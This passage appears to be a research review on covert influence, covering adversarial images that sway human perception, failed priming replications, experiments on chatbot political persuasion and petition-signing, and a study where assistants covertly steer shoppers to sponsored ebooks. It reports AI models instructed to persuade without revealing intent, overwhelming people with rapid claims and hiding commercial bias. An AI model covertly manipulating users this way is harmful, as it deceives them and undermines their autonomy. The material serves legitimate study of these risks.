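Tiny changes are enough because there are so many of them. A very simple classifier might multiply each of an image's 196,608 values by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001 and add up the results. Moving every value by 2 levels, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the total by 196,608 × 2 × 0.001, or about 393. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 1. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes add up in them in a similar way.

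This calculation requires access to the network's internals, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. But a picture that fools one network often fools others with a different design or training data, especially if the attacker computed it against several networks at once. So it was possible that some of these pictures would also work on people.

### Pictures flashed for a fraction of a second

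Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this on 38 people. They computed the alterations to fool ten networks at once, and gave each network a filter that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. Participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns, and pressed a button to say which of two things it showed: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. The brief exposure made people unsure enough for a weak influence to show up in their answers.

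The alterations were 32 levels in size, large enough for people to see on the screen. They might have caused mistakes just by degrading the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues compared them with the same alterations turned upside down. The flipped versions degrade the picture about as much but no longer line up with its contents, and they hardly affected the networks. People made more mistakes with the aligned alterations than with the flipped ones.

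In another test, neither available answer was right. For example, people choosing between "cat" and "dog" saw an aeroplane that the researchers had altered by 40 levels towards one of the two. They picked the intended wrong answer significantly more than half the time, most often when the choice was between "spider" and "snake". Merely making the pictures harder to read could not have caused this bias. It was significant in people's quick answers but not in their slow ones, and people with unlimited time generally still saw what the original photograph showed.

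### Two copies of the same photograph

The 2018 experiment left open whether smaller alterations would work on people who could look for as long as they liked. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They also report a flash experiment with the same design and number of participants as the 2018 one, in which the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with upside-down alterations. When 50 other people did a cat-or-dog version without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the aligned alterations and 8.9% with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that some of this effect may come from alterations covering up useful parts of the picture.

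Their main experiments avoid that problem. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, each altered differently by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels, and could take as long as they wanted to choose between them. In one experiment, with 389 people, the photograph might show a cat, with one copy altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one. In another, with 396 people, the photograph was unrelated to the alteration. One copy might be altered towards "cat", for example, while the other had the same alteration flipped left to right.

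The most convincing version, with another 389 people, used two targets. One copy of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants were sometimes asked which copy looked more like a cat, and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Their choices shifted with the question, in the direction the networks predicted. A preference for the sharper or less distorted copy would not explain this shift, because it would lead a person to pick the same copy both times.

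Averaged over all sizes of alteration, people chose the predicted copy about 53 to 55% of the time in the cat-against-cat design and 55 to 57% in the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger alterations had larger effects, but even the smallest, 2 levels, produced a reliable bias. At that size in the two-target experiment, people chose the predicted copy 52% of the time, while a neural network that wasn't used to compute the alterations chose it 85.3% of the time.

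These percentages are easier to compare if we assume that the alteration decided some choices and the rest were coin tosses. A rate of 52% then means that the alteration decided 4% of people's choices, since the other 96% would split evenly. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network.

Nobody could detect a bias of 2 percentage points by watching their own choices. To have an 80% chance of telling 52% from 50% at the usual 5% significance threshold, an experimenter needs about 4,900 choices and must know which copy was which. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, even though the question told them what to look for. This is better evidence about detection than the button game, although it comes from a short summary without figures.

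People who are looking for alterations also miss many of them. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted 50 pictures, half of them altered, into "perturbed" and "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered pictures when the limit on alterations was 16 levels and 27.4% when it was 8. Alterations made by another method with the same 16-level limit were much easier to spot, so the pattern of an alteration matters as well as its size. But the researchers made these pictures to fool AI systems, and they tested whether people could spot the changes without testing whether the changes influenced them.

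### An influence nobody had described

Adversarial images are the clearest example so far of a computation producing an influence on people that no psychologist had described. According to Elsayed and colleagues, the accepted view in 2018 was that such alterations did not affect human vision. The researchers suspected an effect and designed experiments to find it, as psychologists always have, but no human chose the patterns or could have said beforehand why a particular speckle should suggest a cat. By contrast, the familiar tendency to repeat what brings rewards explains most of the result from Dezfouli's adversary.

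The explanation is still incomplete. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to subtle statistical regularities in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to. Their more specific clue is that people found alterations from a newer type of network more convincing than those from an older type. The newer type relies more on shape, and its alterations follow the edges of objects more closely.

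The choice of network can greatly change how much the alterations affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used networks trained on adversarial images to resist small alterations. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal categories. When the alterations changed a typical pixel value by very roughly 20 levels, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers targeted a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations of the same overall size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

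Observers in that study arguably reported the pictures correctly. If an altered photograph of a dog looks like a frog to most people, the alteration has changed what the picture shows. This objection is weaker for the 2-level alterations, which leave an omelette looking like an omelette. Still, the result suggests that the weak effect of ordinary adversarial images is not the most that can be achieved, and that a model closer to human vision gives far more control over what people see.

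### Do people and machines see the same things?

Researchers disagree about how much such experiments reveal about human vision. Much of the argument concerns a different kind of adversarial image, a pattern that looks meaningless to people but that a network confidently labels as an object. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess the network's label for 48 of these patterns. People chose the network's label over a random alternative 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88% of participants still did better than chance. The researchers concluded that human and machine judgements of such images are robustly related.

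Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* and found much weaker agreement. A participant could count as beating chance by matching the network on just two of the 48 images, and they calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would do so. Real participants matched the network on about 10% of images on average, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched it on even half of the images.

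They also ran new experiments to find out how people were guessing. The network labeled one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, a "volcano." People can easily rule out a random wrong label, but a table lamp or a cigarette lighter can also contain an orange curve. When people chose from four labels, they agreed with the network 49.8% of the time if the wrong labels were random and 28.5% if those labels named objects with similar features, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. With the researchers' own static-like images, agreement fell to chance.

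Zhou and Firestone partly anticipated this point. They distinguished looking *like* something from looking *to be* it. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. They doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. The later side-by-side experiments fit their distinction, since people did not see a cat in the omelette but were still more likely to choose the copy with the cat alteration.

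Dujmović and colleagues are right that people and these networks recognise objects in very different ways, and they point out that the 2018 flash effect was small. This matters a great deal to anyone using the networks as a theory of vision, but someone who wants to influence people needs only a partial overlap between human and machine responses, plus a way to test which images work. A patchy overlap does make the search for such images less reliable, because an image that completely fools a network may have no effect on a person.

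### What happened to subliminal messages and priming

People have worried about unnoticed influence before, and that history is a reason for caution. The cinema experiment that Mercier dismissed came from James Vicary, an American market researcher. In 1957 he claimed that flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coke" too briefly for the audience to notice had raised popcorn sales by more than 50% and Coke sales by 18%. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* recounts that other researchers could not reproduce the result, and that five years later Vicary admitted it was "a gimmick".

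Later laboratory studies found weaker effects that seemed to depend on a desire people already had. In *Subliminal priming and persuasion* (Strahan, Spencer and Zanna, 2002), 81 students went three hours without food or drink, and half of them then drank some water. During a word task, a computer flashed either "thirst" and "dry" or two neutral words for about 16 milliseconds at a time. In a separate check, people could not tell which words had appeared. Among the thirsty students, those shown the thirst words then drank more of a sweet drink than those shown the neutral words. The words made no difference to students who had drunk water. But the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15), so the experiment is only weak evidence that the words work just on thirsty people.

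Karremans and colleagues reported a similar result in 2006: thirsty people chose Lipton Ice more often after the brand name was flashed without their noticing. *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* cites a meta-analysis that put the average effect of subliminal persuasion at a correlation of about 0.06, which would account for less than half of 1% of the variation in people's choices. Even the effect on thirsty people is in some doubt. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice?* reports some hints of an effect in an experiment with 230 people, but no effect in a follow-up with 146 people, all of them made as thirsty as possible.

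Social priming researchers made the bolder claim that words or images people consciously see may change their behaviour without their realising it. In the most famous study, from 1996, the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age. The students then walked down a corridor more slowly than others who had unscrambled neutral sentences. The difference was about one standard deviation, which is very large for such a slight cause, and each of the study's two experiments had only 30 participants.

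In 2012, Doyen and colleagues repeated the study with more people and automatic timing and found no effect. When they led the experimenters to expect slow walking, the effect came back, so the experimenters may have been influencing the students. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) describes how earlier failures were published as discoveries of special conditions under which the effect changed. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had featured priming in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, urged the field's leaders to settle the matter with careful replications, but they never organised them.

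*Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. Twelve of the 18 that involved an author of the original study succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was 0.002 standard deviations. The independent replications are better evidence than statistical corrections, which can only estimate what researchers left out. A large 2023 meta-analysis corrected for unpublished failures and still concluded that priming is real, but Replication Index notes that the preregistered studies in it, which followed a plan set in advance, had an average effect of only 0.02.

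Veerabadran and colleagues mention priming as a precedent for influences that people can't trace, which is now a weak argument. Their own evidence is much stronger than the early priming studies. Each of the three side-by-side experiments had nearly 400 participants. They also claimed a small effect rather than an enormous one, and found it with several designs that rule out different errors. However, seven of them also worked on the 2018 study, so the two studies aren't independent. Experiments by Gaziv and colleagues at MIT independently support the general idea that computed alterations can change what people see, but asking people to name an animal isn't sensitive enough to confirm a bias of 2 percentage points. Confirming it would take an independent repetition of the side-by-side experiments.

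### From seeing to deciding

Priming also shows that an influence on thought tends to fade before it reaches behaviour. People who have just read "nurse" do recognise the word "doctor" faster, but psychologists' claims that such small effects carry over into behaviour have held up less well. Adversarial images have not yet been shown to change behaviour either, only which picture people think looks more like a cat.

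To change a belief or a decision, an alteration would have to push people towards an impression that matters, such as trust. Elsayed and colleagues suggested in 2018 that someone might alter a photograph of a politician to make them look more or less trustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues still called it an open question whether alterations can target anything so far removed from physical appearance. There is no obvious reason why they couldn't, since people can rate faces for trustworthiness and a network can learn to predict the ratings.

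The influence would then have to hold up against everything else the person knows. Participants in the side-by-side experiments had almost nothing else to go on, because the copies were nearly identical and they had to pick one. A voter usually has a party, a record and some opinions to consider, and a shopper has a price. An alteration that breaks ties 4% of the time may do nothing when someone already prefers one option. The alteration would also have to reach the viewer intact. Zhou and Firestone note that a slight rotation or change of size is often enough to stop faint alterations from fooling a machine, and websites resize pictures all the time.

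If an alteration passed all these tests, even a very weak effect could matter to someone who can show altered images to millions of people. Veerabadran and colleagues make this point but acknowledge that they did not test any practical use.

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) extends the method by using image generators to make natural-looking pictures that lie on a neural network's border between two categories. People disagree about what such pictures show, and the researchers used these disagreements to study how individuals differ and to steer what particular people see. Tailoring images to individuals could influence them more strongly than averages over many people suggest, but the study concerns perception rather than belief.

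*Visual Persuasion* (2026) comes closer to real decisions. It edited images so that AI models would choose them over the alternatives, and also ran experiments with 154 people, some of whom compared edited images with the originals. But the edits are easy to see, so they are more like retouching in a product photograph than a hidden signal.

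## Chatbots that out-argue expert persuaders

The faintest alterations to photographs decided about 4% of people's choices between nearly identical pictures. A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot has a far larger effect, moving people's political opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale in recent experiments. This might be due to some hidden trick of wording or timing, or chatbots might simply give people more information than a human persuader can. Most of the evidence comes from three large studies by overlapping teams, all with Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute as first author.

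### Facts did better than psychological techniques

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants, all adults in Britain, though some people took part more than once. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a chatbot for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers measured persuasion by comparing these people's final ratings with those of a control group whom no chatbot had tried to persuade.

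In each conversation, the chatbot received one of eight instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others directed it to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, show that similar people agreed, or draw out the person's views at length before arguing, a technique from door-to-door campaigning called deep canvassing. The most effective instruction was to present plenty of facts and evidence. With it, the chatbot moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points with the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

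Personalisation added little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the chatbots the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and in later experiments also nine details such as age, gender and party. On average this added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and no method of personalising added more than one point. This counts against one version of the worry, that a machine could work out each person's different weak point from their profile. It has less bearing on a shortcut that nearly everyone shares. A seller could have used shoppers' preference for the right-most stockings without knowing anything about them.

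Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing used to train them. But two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size and different only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

The psychologist Tom Stafford thinks these results are good news for human rationality. In *Language models are persuasive*, he argues that no "Words of Power" unlock an unsuspecting person's mind, and that chatbots persuade the way people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. The comparison of instructions supports him in that the well-known psychological techniques did not win. But it cannot settle whether there are unknown ones, because the researchers took every technique on the list from existing research.

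### Training a chatbot to choose whatever works

The persuasion training in the 2025 study is a better test because it did not begin with a named technique. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o, along with each participant's views at the end, to train a second program, called a reward model. It predicted from the conversation so far how persuaded the person would be at the end.

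They then used the reward model in new conversations. On every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last experiment. The reward model scored each draft, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. They gave the reward model no description of a persuasive reply, so it could favour any pattern associated with persuasion in the records, including one that has no name. Dezfouli and colleagues used much the same two-step method in the button game.

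Persuasion training raised effects by up to 51%. Across two of Meta's openly available Llama models, using a reward model to choose among draft replies added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. The smaller Llama model can run on a laptop, and Hackenburg and colleagues report that its effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that the choice hardly mattered. Training the Llama models to imitate some 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations produced no significant gain.

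The reward model was partly choosing replies with more facts, since the Llama models made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation when it picked their replies. But that increase seems too small to explain the 2.3-point gain in persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so 1.15 extra claims would account for about a third of a point. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from comparing instructions, not drafts. Even so, most of the gain probably came from something other than the number of claims.

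That something could be ordinary, such as clearer writing or facts that better answered the person's objection. It could also include a regularity nobody has described. But choosing among a dozen normal drafts is a shallow search, because it can only find replies the chatbot would have drafted anyway. The adversary in the button game practised for up to a million steps, and its moves didn't have to look like normal conversation.

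### The contest with debaters and canvassers

If chatbots persuade by giving information quickly, they should beat even skilled people, who can't type as fast. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text with either a human or one of several leading AI models, and weren't told which. The researchers told the AI to use the facts-and-evidence approach that had worked best in 2025. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

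Every group of humans except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose which policies to argue for.

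| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

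The AI's effect was about 13 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader, and the largest was 4 points below the AI's. Among participants who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

Coaching helped the debaters surprisingly little. The tool let them question the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They went on to write longer messages with more facts in them, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant. The AI's lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1 when the researchers compared each group with the AI in the same experiment. (The table's 4.6 comes from pooling the experiments.)

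Making the AI's replies slower and shorter worked much better. The AI had been writing 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply in another group of conversations, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

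This is good evidence that the AI wasn't relying on a special phrase or turn of argument that works on people, since it could have used one in 55 words. But the restriction changed the length of the messages, their speed, and how much they contained all at once. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments. If so, some of the AI's lead came from overwhelming people, which is closer to manipulation than to giving them reasons.

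The rules of the contest also favored the chatbots. The humans could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and canvassers normally work face to face. The result therefore applies to typed conversations between strangers, and someone with an existing relationship, such as a doctor texting her own patient, might do better.

### Why more claims persuade more

To explain the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims in each conversation that a fact-checker could look up. They then compared the average number of claims with the average effect across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI. The claim count accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect between the groups (R² = 0.89). They measured the count on a logarithmic scale, so doubling it from 5 to 10 was associated with about the same gain as doubling it from 20 to 40. The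 AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down.

Participants' impressions fit this explanation. When the AI had to write short, slow messages, participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7.

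The comparison between the coached debaters and the slowed-down AI fits less well. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims, or 54%, which implies they then made four or five claims per conversation. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters were also persuading people in some other way.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for the effect of claims and say their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might persuade a little by itself. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person finds convincing. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of how strong the case is.

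Judging a case by the number of arguments for it is a shortcut. It usually works, because people with a weak case tend to run out of things to say, and someone who can cite ten relevant facts has probably looked into the subject. It fails when producing arguments takes no effort, as with a chatbot. A listener who relies on it will be impressed by a long list of arguments whether or not they are any good.

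Psychologists have known about this shortcut for decades. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo varied both the number and the quality of the arguments that students read. When the issue did not affect the students personally, more arguments produced more agreement, even if the arguments were poor. When it did affect them, adding poor arguments didn't help. So the chatbots may be exploiting a well-known shortcut, though the ease with which a machine can do so is new.

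Another possible explanation is that people trust facts more from a machine. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the AI researcher Jillian Fisher suspects that people see humans as more fallible. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the debater study did not know whether they were talking to a machine, and human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive.

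Not every study has found that telling chatbots to use facts makes them more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven models the same facts-and-evidence instruction and tested them on two American policy questions, with 19,145 participants. The instruction had no overall advantage over a plain instruction to persuade. Their second experiment measured the change in the share of people on the chatbot's side. The facts-and-evidence instruction increased this effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, but reduced it from 20.4 to 11.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.

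Chen and colleagues also looked for persuasive strategies without starting from a list. They gave a language model small batches of conversations and asked it why some chatbots might have persuaded better than others. This produced ten strategies, and a second model scored 4,790 conversations for each one. Using more sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes of opinion. Urging the person to do something, such as contact a politician, had the strongest association. Chatbots may suggest action to people who are already changing their minds, and the researchers warn against reading the association as cause and effect.

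All ten strategies were familiar ones, such as building rapport, offering a compromise or appealing to fairness. This is mildly reassuring, but the method is a poor way to find an unknown shortcut. A language model learns about persuasion from what people have written about it, so it will tend to identify strategies that people have already described.

### People seldom spotted false claims

A chatbot that has to produce many facts quickly may get more of them wrong. In the 2025 study, an AI system with web search checked 466,769 claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy dropped from 78% to 62%. Using the reward model to choose replies also made the Llama models slightly less accurate.

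The errors seem to have been a side effect of trying to persuade, not the reason the persuasion worked. The researchers told one Llama model to make information up, and it was no more persuasive than the same model given the ordinary instruction to use facts. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the rest of the data, too, conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. In its report on AI trends, the UK AI Security Institute also cautions that the findings do not imply that false claims persuade better than true ones.

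Inaccurate claims don't seem to be any less persuasive than accurate ones. After each conversation in the debater study, participants rated how much their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues compared these ratings with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, and found a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People also felt they had learned just as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

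This is a clear failure of epistemic vigilance, but it has a fairly ordinary explanation. In the plausibility check that Sperber and colleagues describe, listeners compare a new claim with what they already believe. This can catch a claim that a doctor is 22, but it does little against a statistic about housing costs or the result of a foreign pilot scheme, because most people have no belief that would conflict with it. The participants also had no record of their partner's past honesty, so no trick would have been needed to get round their defences.

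The result concerns false statements and does not measure whether participants noticed the attempt to persuade them. A partner that gives one argument after another for the same policy makes its position obvious. The participants probably knew which view it was promoting, and changed their minds anyway.

### Getting people to act

For the fourth experiment in the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to donate to the charity from a £1 bonus. The researchers told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

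Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI was more than three times as effective. It persuaded more people to give and got larger gifts from those who gave.

The researchers asked participants, whether or not they had donated, to rate seven ways their partner might have influenced them, such as stirring their emotions or getting them to commit themselves. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven. As the researchers note, people who feel convinced may give high marks to everything. And the shoppers and students in Nisbett and Wilson's studies were poor judges of what had influenced them, so these ratings are weak evidence about how the AI persuaded people.

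Information may matter less for actions than for opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people to sign real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. In total, 14,779 British adults took part in two experiments. The researchers instructed the AI to get people to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

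In the second experiment, the conversations raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers compared eight strategies. Giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. The strategy that increased signing the most, by 23.7 points, let the AI combine all the others. Across the eight strategies, the effect on opinions was not significantly correlated with the effect on signing (r = 0.18). Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the correlation was only 0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment.

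So Stafford's explanation, that chatbots persuade with evidence and argument, explains changes in people's opinions better than it explains their actions. The eight strategies differed widely. One had people plan when and where they would act, for instance, and another had them imagine regretting it if they didn't. But they all worked about equally well, perhaps because of something they had in common, most likely that the AI asked people to sign. The AI mostly won signatures from people who already supported the cause, and they may have only needed to be asked.

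### How long the effect lasted

Most of the change in opinion wears off. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the debater study's participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments replied, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

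The 1.9 points that remained suggest that some of the change in opinion was real, because participants who had only been telling the researchers what they seemed to want to hear would have had little reason to keep it up for so long. Psychologists generally find that opinions fade faster when people form them without much thought. If the AI had relied on a shallow cue and the humans on good reasons, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans', and it didn't. But so little of either effect remained that the comparison is weak evidence about how the AI persuaded.

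The fading of a chatbot's persuasive effect matters less when the goal is a donation or a signature, because the effect needs to last only a few minutes. Someone who wants a lasting change in public opinion would have to keep the conversations going, which may be hard when nobody is paying people to take part.

### Is there room for an unknown shortcut?

These experiments can be explained without an unknown psychological shortcut. The AI's lead over expert persuaders vanished when it had to write as little and as slowly as they did. The best explanation for the rest of the results is that the AI supplied more claims, perhaps with help from a shortcut that psychologists already know.

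But the experiments were not designed to find unknown shortcuts and could easily have missed one. In the contest over opinions, every AI model had instructions to persuade by giving information, so the fact that it did so shows little about which methods it would find on its own. The reward model had some freedom to find its own methods, and the extra claims seem to explain only a small part of its gain in persuasiveness.

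Counting claims also ignores how a chatbot uses them. If it opens with a very high estimate of what a policy would cost, a fact-checker would record one claim, but the figure may also act as an anchor for every number that follows. Two conversations with 37 claims each could differ in order, emphasis and omissions, and a correlation across 13 averages would not capture those differences. A better test would let a model search freely for persuasive replies, then check whether they persuade better than other replies with equally many and equally good facts.

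Outsiders can't easily look for such a pattern in the existing conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues have published 24 example transcripts from the debater study, but the UK AI Security Institute does not allow them to share the rest. The reasons are that the transcripts often contain personal data and that someone could use them, together with a record of how far each conversation changed the person's mind, to train a more persuasive AI.

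## A shopping assistant that steers people to sponsored books

The chatbots in the political experiments argued for one side of an issue, so people could probably tell which view they were promoting. A shopping assistant can promote one product while seeming only to answer a request. Werner and colleagues' *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) had already shown that this could work, using an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro instructed five newer models to pursue a goal that shoppers did not know about, then measured how often the models achieved it and how often anyone noticed.

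### The bookshop

The 2,012 participants all lived in the United States and regularly read ebooks. Each chose one ebook, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles costing about $3 to $10. A computer randomly picked a fifth of the books each person saw and marked them as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and a shopper who ignored sponsorship would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time.

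Each participant shopped in one of five conditions:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page showed ten books at a time, with two sponsored ones at the top.
- Chat placement: an AI assistant recommended five books per request, with the sponsored one first, but had instructions to ignore sponsorship.
- Persuasion: the assistant wrote a description of each book and had instructions to steer people to the sponsored one without saying so.
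- Persuasion with labels: the assistant had the same goal, but participants got a warning that it would promote some products, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside them.
- Concealed persuasion: the assistant also had to avoid arousing suspicion.

The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. Salvi and colleagues recorded which book people chose, whether they would give it up for a dollar, and whether they had noticed any bias. The table shows the results for choice and detection.

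| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Points above chance | Noticed any bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.4 | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 6.8 | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 41.2 | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 35.5 | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 20.7 | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

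Putting sponsored books first did little by itself, and on the search page the result was not significantly different from chance. Instructions to persuade had a much larger effect, 41.2 points above chance, and concealment roughly halved it to 20.7. The chat condition that only placed sponsored books first is arguably a fairer baseline than chance, because the sponsored book usually came first in the persuasion conditions too. Against that baseline, concealment cut the effect from 34.4 points to 13.8, or by 60%.

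If people the assistant didn't sway picked a sponsored book one time in five, then persuasion determined about 52% of choices ((61.2 − 20) ÷ 80), and concealed persuasion determined about 26%. The faintest alterations to photographs determined about 4%.

Salvi and colleagues ran the first three conditions in January 2026 and the last two in February, so people were not randomly assigned across all five. Differences between the two groups of recruits could have shifted the figures a little, but they are unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

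The labels and warning lowered the rate of sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, adjusted for the number of comparisons, runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible.

Salvi and colleagues conclude that persuasion drove the effect and the chat format added little. They are right that chat alone hardly changed people's choices. But the search page never carried descriptions written to sell the sponsored books, and such descriptions on an ordinary web page might have worked nearly as well as an assistant.

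### How many people noticed?

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked, from all the books they had seen, the ones that the assistant or search page seemed biased towards. Each person's score was the share of these picks that were sponsored, and anyone who said no scored zero.

The average score is therefore the share of people who noticed something multiplied by their accuracy. For persuasion, this is 22.3% × 80.1%, or about 18%. For concealed persuasion, the same calculation gives 9.9% instead of the reported 9.5%, because the researchers averaged each figure over the five models separately.

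People who answered no to the first question scored zero, so the score mostly measures whether people noticed anything. More than three-quarters of those who met the openly persuasive assistant answered no. Those who answered yes could usually say what the assistant was promoting. When the assistant concealed its persuasion, the score dropped mostly because fewer people noticed (14.6%, down from 22.3%). Among those who did notice, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 68.0%, but that difference was not significant, and only 59 people in the concealed condition had noticed anything.

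About 11% of people reported bias even in the two placement conditions, where no assistant was trying to persuade them. Under concealment, 14.6% reported it, which was not significantly more. But they were significantly more accurate than the people who reported bias in chat placement, so some of them had noticed real bias.

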